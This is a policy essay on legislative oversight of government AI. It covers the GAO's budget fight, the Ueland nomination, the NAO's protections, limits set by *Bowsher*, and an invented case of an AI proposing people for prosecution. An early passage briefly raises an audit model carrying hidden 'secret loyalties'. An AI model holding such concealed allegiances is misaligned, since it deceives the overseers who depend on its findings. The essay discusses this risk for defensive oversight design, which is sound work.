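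Suppose a system produces a million log entries, 50 of which record an official misusing it. A tool that finds 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless entries would flag about 1,045 entries, including 45 real cases. Two auditors could read them all in a couple of weeks, and would have to anyway under the GAO's rule that people review what AI produces.

It is harder to know what the tool missed. If the auditors read 3,000 of the remaining entries at random and found no misuse, they could be fairly confident that misuse affected fewer than one entry in a thousand, but that would still allow for almost 1,000 cases. They would learn more by adding invented examples of misuse to a copy of the logs and counting how many the tool found, though this would test only the kinds of misuse they had thought of. An official who expected an audit might also word a request innocently,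 for example by asking for everyone who attended a certain event instead of naming the government's opponents.

So people who understood the agency and its politics would still have to instruct the tool. The auditors would also have to choose its supplier carefully, because a model from the company that built the audited system might share that system's faults or, in the worst case, its secret loyalties. They could not send logs from military and intelligence systems to an ordinary commercial service. For these logs, the GAO would need a suitable model on computers approved for their level of secrecy, and engineers with the clearances to run it.

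## Whether a legislative monitor can stay out of party politics

A legislative monitor is vulnerable to party politics even if it has good engineers and a right to see an agency's logs. Working for the legislature separates it from the president or prime minister, but parties run legislatures. A party that dislikes the monitor's findings can cut its budget, choose its head or steer it towards other subjects. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, in 2025 a House subcommittee voted to halve the budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and President Trump is now trying to put a White House official in charge of the GAO.

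### Why Congress closed OTA

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislature's own budget, told the House in 1995 that OTA duplicated other offices. He acknowledged its "invaluable service" but argued that the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had scientific staff who could do the same work. The complaint was older than the Republican majority. The CRS quotes Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the equivalent Senate subcommittee, telling a hearing in 1979 that he often heard it. Republicans had also promised to shrink government, and they also cut the GAO's budget by about a quarter over the next two years.

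The duplication argument looks weaker in hindsight. The GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, so it was slow to take over OTA's work. The saving was also small, because OTA's last full budget was roughly 1% of legislative branch spending.

Another explanation is that Republicans resented OTA's work on missile defence. In 1984, a year after President Reagan announced a programme to protect the country from nuclear missiles, OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA refused after outside experts reviewed it. In 1988 a longer OTA study warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

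The evidence that these reports led to the closure is circumstantial. Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, for the first time in 40 years, and ended OTA's funding within the year. But the 1988 study was seven years old by then, and a Republican Senate had kept funding OTA through most of the Reagan years. Some Republicans also defended the office. Amo Houghton of New York persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final law left it out. Resentment probably lost OTA some support, but the drive to cut spending explains the timing better.

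OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, but this could not save the office because the board did not control its funding. The House did not appoint its board members for the new Congress, leaving only senators on the board. President Clinton, a Democrat, vetoed the first version of the spending bill, but he called it "disciplined" and objected only to Congress funding itself before the rest of the government. A party can therefore close a small office without showing that its work was biased.

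### The vote to halve the GAO's budget

In 2025 House Republicans did give bias as a reason for a proposed cut to the GAO's budget. The subcommittee that Packard once chaired voted six to four to reduce it from $811.9 million to $415 million for fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The committee's Republican leadership wrote that the cut would curtail the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats on the subcommittee thought the motive was the GAO's nearly 40 open investigations into impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has approved.

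Saving money does not explain the vote, because the bill cut the GAO by almost $400 million but was only $51 million smaller than the previous year's. Most of the money would have gone to other parts of the legislative branch, including a 5% increase for the House itself. The phrase "self-directed" is also hard to defend, because the GAO starts little of its work on its own, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires it to report impoundments.

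Congress did not adopt the cut, and the spending law it passed in November 2025 kept the GAO at about $812 million for fiscal 2026. Spending bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the minority party some influence over them. OTA had the same protection in principle, but senators are less likely to hold up a whole spending bill for an office that costs $22 million. This is a reason to put a monitor of government AI inside a large audit office, where it would be harder to defund quietly, even though it would then be drawn into that office's disputes.

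The GAO still lost staff because of the fight, although it had asked for $933 million partly to rebuild its workforce. Its request for fiscal 2027 is about 6% more than Congress gave it for 2026.

### How the Comptroller General gets the job

A 1980 law sets up a commission whenever the post of Comptroller General falls vacant. Its ten members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairs and ranking members of the two committees that oversee government operations. If one party controls both chambers, it has six of the ten seats. The commission must recommend at least three people to the president, who nominates someone for the Senate to confirm by a simple majority.

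Congress has recommended candidates in this way three times. Krawzak (2026) recounts in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the commission's members agreed on eight names in 1981, from which President Reagan chose Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members could not agree, so each party sent its own list. President Clinton nominated David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. The parties sent separate lists again in 2010, and President Obama nominated Gene Dodaro, whom the Senate confirmed without opposition. The process produced heads whom both parties accepted even when the commission split. But it was slow, and each of the last two vacancies lasted more than two years.

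Removing a Comptroller General is much harder than appointing one. Congress can do it only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a listed cause, such as permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General by either method. These rules protect an independent auditor from the president, but they would make it just as hard for Congress to remove a president's ally.

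### The Ueland nomination

Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has been acting head of the GAO since then. The commission never met. On 11 November 2026, eight days after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by 8 a.m. the next day. Heckman (2026) pointed out in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* that the previous search had taken more than a year.

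On 16 November, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at the White House budget office (OMB), to head the GAO. Ueland had spent years as a senior aide to Senate Republicans and had worked for Trump in both terms. OMB has fought with the GAO since Trump's first term, and Krawzak's *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026) describes the nomination of a top OMB official to lead the GAO as unprecedented.

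Opponents objected to the selection process and to Ueland himself. In an article for Fortune, Dodaro and Walker insisted that the law requires the commission to send the president a list. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that OMB was refusing to cooperate with GAO audits while Ueland was helping to run OMB. Lindgrensavage (2026), in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog*, adds that Ueland has supported "pocket rescissions", in which a president cancels approved spending so late in the year that the money expires before Congress can act. The GAO considers them illegal. The conflict would extend to AI because OMB writes the government-wide rules on how agencies use it, and Ueland would lead audits of whether agencies follow those rules.

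Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had sent separate lists last time. His second point is true, but he left out that the commission had interviewed candidates before it split. Another Republican, James Lankford, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure about its spirit, according to *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* (Bracken, 2026). Lankford is probably right about the letter, because the 1980 law requires the commission to recommend people but does not expressly require the president to wait for its list or choose from it. Congressional leaders who want the president's candidate can therefore avoid this safeguard by not convening the commission.

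At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland promised to "call it as I see it" and denied that he was anyone's plant or lackey. He also said that he and his boss, the budget director Russell Vought, had barely discussed the job. Senators found this hard to believe because the two work together and Vought has said that the GAO "shouldn't exist".

Walker's record is some precedent for taking such a pledge seriously. He had been an official in Reagan's Labor Department, and as Comptroller General he sued a Republican vice president. A head who serves one long term and cannot be reappointed has little reason to keep pleasing the people who chose him. But Walker had the support of both parties and had left the executive years earlier, whereas Ueland would come straight from the office that the GAO most often criticises. Even if he were fair, Democrats might not believe him. In an open letter, 540 former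 GAO employees warned that evidence becomes easy to dismiss when one party regards the agency's leadership as partisan.

Some Republicans also had doubts. John Curtis of Utah first worried that Ueland was too partisan, then announced that he would vote yes because Ueland had promised to be independent. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) quotes Curtis's plan to use oversight to hold Ueland to that promise. That would be difficult, because the Senate alone could not dismiss Ueland for breaking it.

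Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, has been a bigger obstacle. He doubted that Ueland could withstand pressure from the people who had put him there, and he refused to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a single vote with many other nominees. The committee approved Ueland on 1 December in a party-line vote of eight to seven (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The next day Tillis said he would keep blocking the nomination. By then he was objecting to the bypassed commission, not to Ueland himself, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). On 4 December he again refused to let the Senate hurry (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*).

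Ueland was still waiting for a full Senate vote at that point. Republican leaders can hold a separate vote on him, but they have little time to spare before this Congress ends in early January. If they don't vote by then, the nomination lapses. Democrats will control the next Senate, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan search, Heckman reported.

If the Senate confirms Ueland, his term will run until 2041. Under a Democratic Congress, a committee could still require him to conduct an audit within its jurisdiction. But he would decide how many people to assign, what to examine without a request, and whether to send a formal demand or sue when an agency withholds its records. A monitor of government AI would need those powers most when investigating a project the president cared about.

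So far the GAO has fared better than the inspectors general, whom Trump dismissed by email in one evening. This is partly because of the Senate's role in the appointment, but also because of a short calendar and one senator who no longer faces re-election. If Republicans had held the Senate in November, they would have had two more years to confirm Ueland.

### Whether the GAO favours Democrats

In September 2026 the GAO found that Trump had broken the law by cancelling $810 million of spending without Congress's approval. Vought responded that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal opinions depended on whether a Democrat was in the White House. If he is right, having the GAO monitor power would be a mistake, because Republicans would have good reason to ignore its findings.

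The best evidence for Vought's charge is a pair of GAO decisions about withheld money. In January 2020 the GAO found that Trump's budget office broke the impoundment law by holding back military aid for Ukraine. In June 2021 it found that President Biden did not break the same law by pausing money for a wall on the Mexican border. The GAO said the Ukraine delay was a policy choice, which the law forbids, while the wall money was held up by steps such as environmental reviews. Many Republicans thought Biden's pause was plainly a policy choice too, since he had campaigned against the wall. The law does make this distinction, but a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the GAO applied it equally strictly to both presidents.

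Other decisions went against Democrats on matters they cared about:

- In 2014 the GAO found that Obama's Defense Department had broken the law by transferring five Guantánamo detainees, in exchange for a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the required notice.
- In 2015 it found that Obama's Environmental Protection Agency had used illegal "covert propaganda" on social media to promote a water rule.
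- In 2023 it decided that Biden's plan to cancel student debt counted as a rule that Congress could vote to overturn. Both chambers did so, and Biden had to use his veto.

The GAO's audits follow a similar pattern. The GAO criticised Biden's Education Department over student aid, and its audit of DOGE at the labour board helped the Trump administration. Some Democrats have also found the agency too timid. When Representative Ro Khanna told Dodaro in February 2025 that this was no time for caution, Dodaro replied that he had to prepare carefully because he wanted to win if he went to court.

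The GAO has found far more impoundment violations under Trump than under Biden, but that count alone cannot show whether the GAO is biased. An unbiased auditor would also find more violations under a president who withheld more money, and Trump's budget office openly opposes the impoundment law. A fair test would compare the GAO's decisions on similar conduct under different presidents. The Ukraine and border wall decisions nearly allow that comparison, but one debatable pair is not enough to support a charge as broad as Vought's.

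Several people on the right disagree with Vought. Paul told his committee that there was "bipartisan agreement that the GAO does a good job and is objective", at the meeting where he advanced Ueland's nomination. The National Taxpayers Union, a conservative group, helped write a guide to the selection process that Paul had skipped. Joyce's *A Strong GAO is Essential to Fiscal Responsibility* describes a report on the GAO by Dan Lips and Soren Dayton of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. They want to strengthen the agency and have the executive tell departments to cooperate with it.

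Lips and Dayton also want the GAO to avoid "unnecessary political conflict", so they would end its role in enforcing the impoundment law, including its power to sue. Joyce, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, agrees that this would protect the agency, but thinks some conflict is unavoidable if the GAO is doing its job. Conflict is even harder to avoid for a monitor of power concentration. An audit of software purchases may embarrass officials from both parties' administrations, but a report that the police can now use AI to search for the president's opponents would always concern the sitting president, whose party would probably call it partisan.

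A party can also influence the agenda without accusing anyone of bias, because the majority decides which laws require a GAO audit and which reports get a hearing. Joyce notes that GAO officials testified to Congress about a quarter less often in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and about half as often as the agency had planned. He suspects the majority did not want to draw attention to criticism of the administration.

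The minority's influence is less secure because the GAO accepts requests from ranking members as a matter of its own policy, which a new Comptroller General could end without asking Congress.

### How Britain protects the NAO

The NAO has stronger protection on all three points, at least on paper. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and the opposition MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee has to agree to the appointment. American law gives the minority party no comparable say, because a president whose party controls the Senate can fill the equivalent post without any minority votes.

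The opposition's agreement may matter more than the candidate's previous job. Amyas Morse also moved from the executive to the office that audits it, leaving his post as commercial director of the Ministry of Defence to become head of the NAO in 2009. Edward Leigh, the Conservative who chaired the committee under a Labour government, agreed to his appointment, and it caused no dispute like the one over Ueland.

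The NAO's money comes through the Public Accounts Commission, a group of nine MPs separate from the Public Accounts Committee. Its members include the committee's chair and the Leader of the House, who is the only minister allowed to belong. The commission examines the NAO's proposed budget, takes advice from the committee and the Treasury, and presents the budget to the Commons for approval, so a minister could not punish the NAO simply by putting a smaller figure in the Treasury's spending plans. A party would find the NAO's agenda hardest to influence, because the NAO's head must consider the committee's suggestions but does not have to follow them.

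No British government has seriously tested these arrangements. The closest to a public fight was in 2018, when Morse published a letter accusing Esther McVey, the work and pensions secretary, of misrepresenting an NAO report on Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit. McVey apologised to the Commons, and Morse served the rest of his term. But this was a dispute with one minister about one report, and the government had not tried to weaken the NAO.

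The Audit Commission oversaw the audit of English local councils, and ministers appointed its members. In 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would abolish the commission, mainly to save money. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2014, and the commission closed in 2015. The NAO has much closer ties to Parliament, which would make abolishing it far more controversial. But its protections also rest on ordinary Acts, which a government with a loyal majority could change. The custom that an opposition MP chairs the Public Accounts Committee has lasted since the nineteenth century, partly because each party expects to be in opposition again. A government trying to ensure it never lost power would have less reason to respect the custom.

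### Designs that might help

The table compares four ways of keeping a party from controlling a monitor. None of them protects every point.

| Design | Money | Head | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split board, as at OTA | No protection | Neither party can appoint or dismiss the director alone | Neither party can order a study through the board alone |
| Separate party staffs, as O'Keefe proposes | The minority gets a protected share, if Congress funds the office at all | Each party has its own senior staff | Each party chooses its own subjects |
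| Appointment by Congress alone, as Joyce proposes | No protection | The president has no role, but a majority might choose alone | No protection |
| Consent of the opposition, as at the NAO | A commission of MPs proposes the budget | Neither side can choose alone | The head decides |

An evenly split board works best when both parties want the answer. Members from both parties might approve a study of whether an army system works, for example, but the president's party could use its half of the votes to block a study of whether the president can use that system against opponents. OTA partly avoided this problem by also taking requests from committee chairs, but chairs belong to the majority party. A monitor's board should therefore supervise its budget and standards, and let the director choose what to study.

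Separate party staffs would prevent such a block, but they would make the office less credible. The former GAO employees worried that Congress would lose a set of facts that both parties accept, and an office with two party staffs might never produce one. The arrangement might work for a technology office that helps members question officials, but it would work poorly for an audit office, because agencies and courts have to be able to rely on its reports.

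Joyce sees no reason for a president to appoint the head of a congressional agency. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate already choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, without the president. But both usually belong to the majority party in their chambers, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. A Comptroller General chosen this way would be less exposed to pressure from the president but more exposed to pressure from the congressional majority.

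Taking the president out of the appointment could also weaken the GAO in court. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by Congress could not bring lawsuits to enforce the law. An agency might argue that this ruling bars a Comptroller General appointed by Congress from suing it for records. Congress could reduce this risk by having a committee subpoena the records and sue for them itself, but the committee's majority would have to agree.

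Requiring both parties' consent is probably the best protection for the choice of head, and the United States could adopt it without giving up presidential nomination. The Senate could change its rules to consider only nominees the commission had recommended, and the commission could require support from members of both parties for each name. A future majority could still change those rules, but it would have to do so openly, before voting on a particular person.

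The drawback is that if either party can block a candidate, the post may stay empty for years. Joyce warns that an acting head has less protection and authority than a confirmed one, though Congress could give an acting Comptroller General the same protection against removal. A long vacancy need not give the president a say in who leads the office, because by law a departing Comptroller General can name the acting head if there is no deputy, as Walker did with Dodaro in 2008.

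Agenda control may be the easiest problem to reduce. Congress could require an annual report on coercive AI that covers the same questions each year, whichever party holds the White House. The GAO would not have to justify each investigation of a president, and readers could compare one administration's answers with the next's. If the GAO had examined withheld spending this way since 1974, it would be easier to tell whether Vought is right.

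## What happens after a legislative monitor reports a problem

An annual report on coercive AI would help only if someone acted on it. Neither the GAO nor the NAO can make an agency change anything. They rely on officials to accept a recommendation, a committee to call those officials to a hearing, or a legislature to change the agency's budget or the law.

### How often agencies act on a finding

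Agencies eventually carry out most of what auditors recommend. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 puts the share carried out within five years at 77%, just below the target of 80%. Until 2024 GAO allowed four years, and its last figure on that basis was 70%, so the higher number does not mean that agencies have become more cooperative. GAO staff generally check progress at least once a year and ask for evidence that the agency has acted.

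The National Audit Office reports that departments fully or partly accepted 96% of the 1,716 recommendations it made between April 2019 and March 2025. They had carried out 69% and were working on another 401. The NAO counts recent recommendations along with old ones, so its rate is not directly comparable with the GAO's.

These averages probably overstate how often agencies would follow the recommendations of a monitor of power concentration, because they include many recommendations that no official has a strong reason to resist. The Department of Homeland Security may have had such a reason to reject the body camera recommendation, which could have taken the decision to record away from its officers.

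Agencies also carry out some recommendations very late. In October 2024 the Education Department set minimum opening hours for student loan call centres, as the GAO had recommended in 2016. In eight years, an agency could replace an AI system several times.

If an agency ignores a recommendation, legislators have stronger options:

- **A hearing.** Officials have to explain themselves in public. British officials can expect this after most major NAO reports, but American officials often avoid it.
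- **A subpoena.** A committee can demand documents or testimony, but enforcing the demand can be slow. A House committee subpoenaed President Trump's former White House counsel in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.
- **A funding condition.** Congress gave the Defense Department $2 billion less than it requested for some activities in fiscal 2025, partly because the GAO had found money left over from earlier years. It could also forbid spending on an AI system until the agency keeps proper logs.
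- **A new law.** The GAO contributed to several parts of the 2025 tax and spending law, including one that requires quarterly reports on new money for air traffic control. Congress could require similar reports on AI.

A finding about missing checks can lead an agency to restore them. In 2024 the NAO found that the Home Office had skipped some of its usual procedures when it bought a site for housing asylum seekers, which turned out to be unsuitable. The department now says that all such purchases must go through set stages and get formal approval under a Cabinet Office process. This is encouraging for a monitor of government AI, although the Home Office had its own reason to change because it had wasted money.

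### How long an audit takes

The GAO's audit of AI purchases and its September 2026 audit of DOGE each took 18 months. The GAO reports that it delivers 98% of its products on time, but that figure comes from a survey of congressional staff on whether the work arrived when they needed it, so a two-year audit can count as on time.

The GAO's lawyers can work much faster when the facts are clear. In September 2026 they took four days to rule on the president's cancellation of $810 million. Auditors examining an AI system could rarely work that fast, because they would first have to find out what the system did. But they could tell a committee about an urgent problem before finishing the full report.

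### Why the GAO cannot order a system switched off

Congress cannot solve the problem of delay by letting the GAO itself shut down an AI system. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a 1985 law meant to reduce the federal deficit. If the deficit was projected to exceed a set limit, the Comptroller General reviewed estimates from two budget offices and reported how much to cut from each programme. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

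The Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the Comptroller General answers to Congress because Congress can remove him. Deciding what a law requires, in a way that binds the president, is part of executing the law. Congress may not execute the laws, so it may not give that job to an officer it can remove. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that removal is too difficult to give Congress much control over the Comptroller General.

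An order to switch off an AI system would almost certainly count as executing the law, so Congress could not give the GAO the power to issue one. The GAO can investigate, conclude that an agency is breaking the law and publish that conclusion, because this helps Congress do its own work. Congress could not give a committee the power to order a shutdown either, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

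Congress could give up its power to remove the Comptroller General, which would answer Burger's objection. But under the *Slaughter* ruling of June 2026, the president could then probably dismiss the Comptroller General at will. An American monitor therefore probably can't have both the power to stop a system and independence from the president.

Belonging to Congress also protects the GAO. POGO's *Congress Must Protect the GAO from Executive Overreach*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for government accountability, reports that DOGE tried to place a team inside the GAO in May 2025. The GAO refused because executive orders do not apply to the legislative branch.

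Parliament faces no such constitutional barrier and could give the NAO the power to stop AI systems. The NAO's head already has to approve the release of money from the Exchequer, the government's central account. But this approval is a check that Parliament has authorised the spending, and the NAO could not realistically use it to stop one AI system.

### When the executive rejects a finding

The GAO has more legal power over withheld money than over almost anything else it examines. According to the GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a president who wants to cancel approved spending can hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to agree. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling the spending, the president must release the money. The Comptroller General can sue a president who refuses, and a court can order the money released, according to Columbia Law School's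 *Appropriated, but Unobligated*.

During 2025 the GAO found that the administration had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, libraries, early childhood education, medical research and disaster relief, among other things (Talking Points Memo, *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment*). The White House budget office rejected the first finding within about a week. Government Executive (2025) reported that the office's general counsel also complained that the GAO had around 50 inquiries open with the office, and that Russell Vought, the budget director, later would not agree to spend the money the GAO had identified.

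The GAO did not sue at that point. A spokesperson told MeriTalk in the summer of 2025 that a lawsuit was a "last resort". In the law's first 50 years the GAO sued only once, over housing money in 1975, and the administration released the money before the court decided. No court has settled whether the Comptroller General may sue to enforce a spending law. An administration could use *Bowsher* to argue that bringing such a suit is an executive power, which the Comptroller General may not exercise.

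The cancellation of September 2026 left little time for a lawsuit. President Trump proposed it on 25 September, and the money was due to expire on the 30th. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded on the 29th that the president could not hold the money past its expiry date. But the Comptroller General must by law notify Congress and then wait for 25 days of congressional session before suing. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) said the finding would probably have no practical effect unless the GAO went to court, and that White House officials do not feel bound by it.

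People who lose funding may be unable to sue in the GAO's place. In August 2025 an appeals court ruled that only the GAO can sue under the 1974 law (Roll Call, *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO*, 2025). The Supreme Court then let the administration cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid. The Court said the government had probably shown that the law did not allow the recipients' lawsuit, but that this was not a final decision.

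The Court also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, which matters less for the domestic programmes Trump targeted in 2026. The National Urban League and several housing groups have challenged part of that cancellation, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026).

Legislators can still use a finding that the president ignores. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined Democrats in condemning the 2026 cancellation, and Democrats are trying to tighten the wording of the next spending bills to prevent another one (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). Brookings explains that disputes over spending law have mostly ended in political settlements of this kind, partly because it is often unclear who has standing to sue.

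A finding about AI would have less legal force than one about withheld money. The Comptroller General can sue over money that the president refuses to spend, but that power wouldn't cover an agency that runs an unlawful AI system, because the agency is spending money. The GAO could sue the agency for its records, but not to make it stop using the system.

### Logs, alerts and more auditors

Forethought proposes several ways to make oversight faster, including mandatory logs. Auditors could start reading these logs soon after a complaint instead of spending months asking officials what happened, as the GAO had to in some of its DOGE audits.

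A useful log would record each instruction, who gave it, any later change and whether a person approved the result. It would not show whether a minister or department head had told a junior official what to type. Treating the logs as federal records, as Forethought suggests, would make it illegal to destroy them without authorisation, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Automatically copying the logs to a separate body as the system runs would protect them better, though a single store of sensitive searches would attract spies.

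Forethought also proposes that AI systems automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to something like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some secret surveillance. This could cut the delay from months to hours. The Forethought article says the technology still needs pilots and adaptation to classified systems, so nobody knows how well it would work in government.

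That court has some relevant experience because the government must report its own violations of the court's orders. In January 2009 officials told the court that the National Security Agency had been checking Americans' phone records against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard. The judge then required the court's approval for most individual searches. This worked because the agency needed the court's permission to collect the records. But the violations had started in 2006, at least two years before officials reported them. A court that only received alerts and had no permission to withdraw would also have much less influence.

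A committee could not order an agency to stop. Its majority might also ignore an alert about its own party's president, so alerts should go to the ranking minority member at the same time as the chair. The agency should not be able to change what triggers an alert without telling the committee, since it could otherwise switch off the most embarrassing ones. The committee would also need staff to read the alerts, many of which would be about harmless activity.

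Forethought also proposes giving the GAO more capacity to audit national security AI. The GAO can already influence secret programmes. It briefs the defence committees orally on highly classified aircraft, missiles and space systems, and in 2025 it credited one of these assessments with saving about $4 billion. More engineers with security clearances would let it do similar work on military AI and start new audits sooner. They would help less with intelligence agencies, which can lawfully withhold much of what auditors need.

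Congress could add any of these measures to the annual defence and intelligence bills. Forethought points out that these bills have to pass every year, so adding a provision to them is easier than passing a separate law.

### Requiring approval before use

O'Keefe's proposal would reverse the usual order, so that Congress would examine an AI system before an agency could use it. Adapted slightly, the steps are:

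1. Congress lists the functions it wants to protect, such as criminal investigation, prosecution and domestic military operations, and bans AI from them unless a law allows it. It approves testing and some low-risk kinds of AI in advance.
2. An agency builds and tests a prototype with money that Congress has provided, and asks committees which tests they want.
3. The president sends Congress a description of the system, its test results and safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which later changes the agency could make.
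4. Congress's own AI experts examine the proposal, and the two branches negotiate.
5. Congress passes an ordinary law approving that system. The law could expire after a set time, or cancel the approval if the agency breaks its conditions.

This avoids the problems in *Bowsher* and *Chadha*, because Congress acts by passing laws and no congressional officer gives orders to the executive.

The obvious objection is gridlock, since Congress struggles to pass routine bills and a party might block a useful system just to hurt the president. O'Keefe replies that early Congresses decided military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in big defence purchases. These examples show that Congress can make detailed decisions, but not that it could keep up with AI systems that change every few months.

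A better reply is that O'Keefe's plan would at least change the effect of gridlock. At present, an agency can usually keep using a system if Congress fails to act, but under the plan the system would stay off. That would protect against dangerous systems, but it would also keep good ones from investigators who need them. Congress could reduce the delay by putting approvals in the annual defence bill, though few members would then study each system closely.

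The plan also has gaps. O'Keefe suggests approving "narrow" AI in advance, which could include facial recognition that police can use to identify protesters. An agency could also keep a system in "testing" for years while using its results, a risk O'Keefe recognises and thinks careful drafting could manage. Prosecuting officials who broke the rules would fall to the Justice Department, so a president could protect them. Suppliers might be more cautious, because a later administration could still prosecute them.

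Congress would also have to pass the plan. A president who expected to lose power under it would probably veto it, and supporters would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

### A hypothetical case: AI that proposes people for prosecution

*This example is invented.* In January 2027 the US Justice Department starts planning an AI system that merges immigration, benefit, mortgage and purchased location records. The system launches in January 2028 and proposes 200 people a week for prosecution. In March 2028 a senior official has the contractor add an instruction to look first at donors to certain campaign groups. In the British version, the Home Office does the same on the same dates.

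The table assumes current law, except that Congress has restored OTA's funding under the 1972 Act.

| Monitor | Who learns of the system, and when | What it may publish | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive institute (CAISI) | Its engineers, in 2027, if the Justice Department asks for a test | Whatever its superiors allow | The attorney general or the president |
| GAO | Its auditors, in 2027 if they notice a public record of the plan, otherwise after launch | A public report, with sensitive details in a restricted version for Congress | The same officials, Congress by law, or a court |
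| Technology office (OTA) | Its engineers, in 2027, if a committee chair, the board or the director starts a study | Its analysis and options for Congress, without secret details | The same as for the GAO |
| NAO | Its auditors, from spending plans in 2027 or whenever the Comptroller and Auditor General chooses to look | A public report on costs, safeguards and results, without questioning the policy's aims | Ministers, Parliament, a court or the data protection regulator |

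The executive institute has the best chance of seeing a working system before launch. Its engineers could show that the system would obey an order to look for political opponents, and the department could fix this without publicity. But if they tested the system in autumn 2027 and did not test it again, they would miss the instruction added in March. If they did find it, they would report to superiors who serve the same president as the official who gave the order.

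The GAO might learn of the plan early, because the Privacy Act generally requires agencies to publish a notice about a new system of personal records, but the department might claim that an older notice already covered the system. Suppose a ranking member asks for an audit at launch and the GAO agrees. If the audit takes 18 months, the report will appear in July 2029, when the system will have proposed about 15,600 people.

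If the department had kept logs and handed them over, the auditors could find the March instruction and brief the committee immediately. Congress could pass a bill to cut off the money, but the president could veto it. A judge could dismiss a case against a defendant whom prosecutors had unfairly singled out, but the defendant would have to prove it, and the GAO's report might be the best evidence available.

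The technology office could warn Congress in 2027 that anyone who controlled the system's instructions could aim it at political opponents. A short memo would be more useful than a full assessment, which would probably not be ready before launch. Congress could then make funding depend on logs and a second official's approval for every change. The engineers would not learn of the March instruction unless they kept watching after launch.

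Under O'Keefe's plan, the department could not launch the system until Congress approved it. The March instruction would break the law if the approval had ruled out such changes. Someone would still have to discover the instruction, so logs and alerts would matter even with advance approval.

The NAO could report that the Home Office had changed the system without proper approval. The Public Accounts Committee could then question the department's most senior official in public. Britain's data protection regulator can order a public body to stop using personal data unlawfully, a power that neither audit office has. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service would also make its own charging decisions for most suspects in serious cases, but this would be a weak check if its lawyers approved charges against nearly everyone put forward.

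Whichever body does the monitoring, the contractor's engineer who adds the March instruction would probably be the first to know about it. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress, and the same protection could cover contractors working on police and prosecution systems. This protection would not help if the official could change the instruction alone, or if another AI system made the change.
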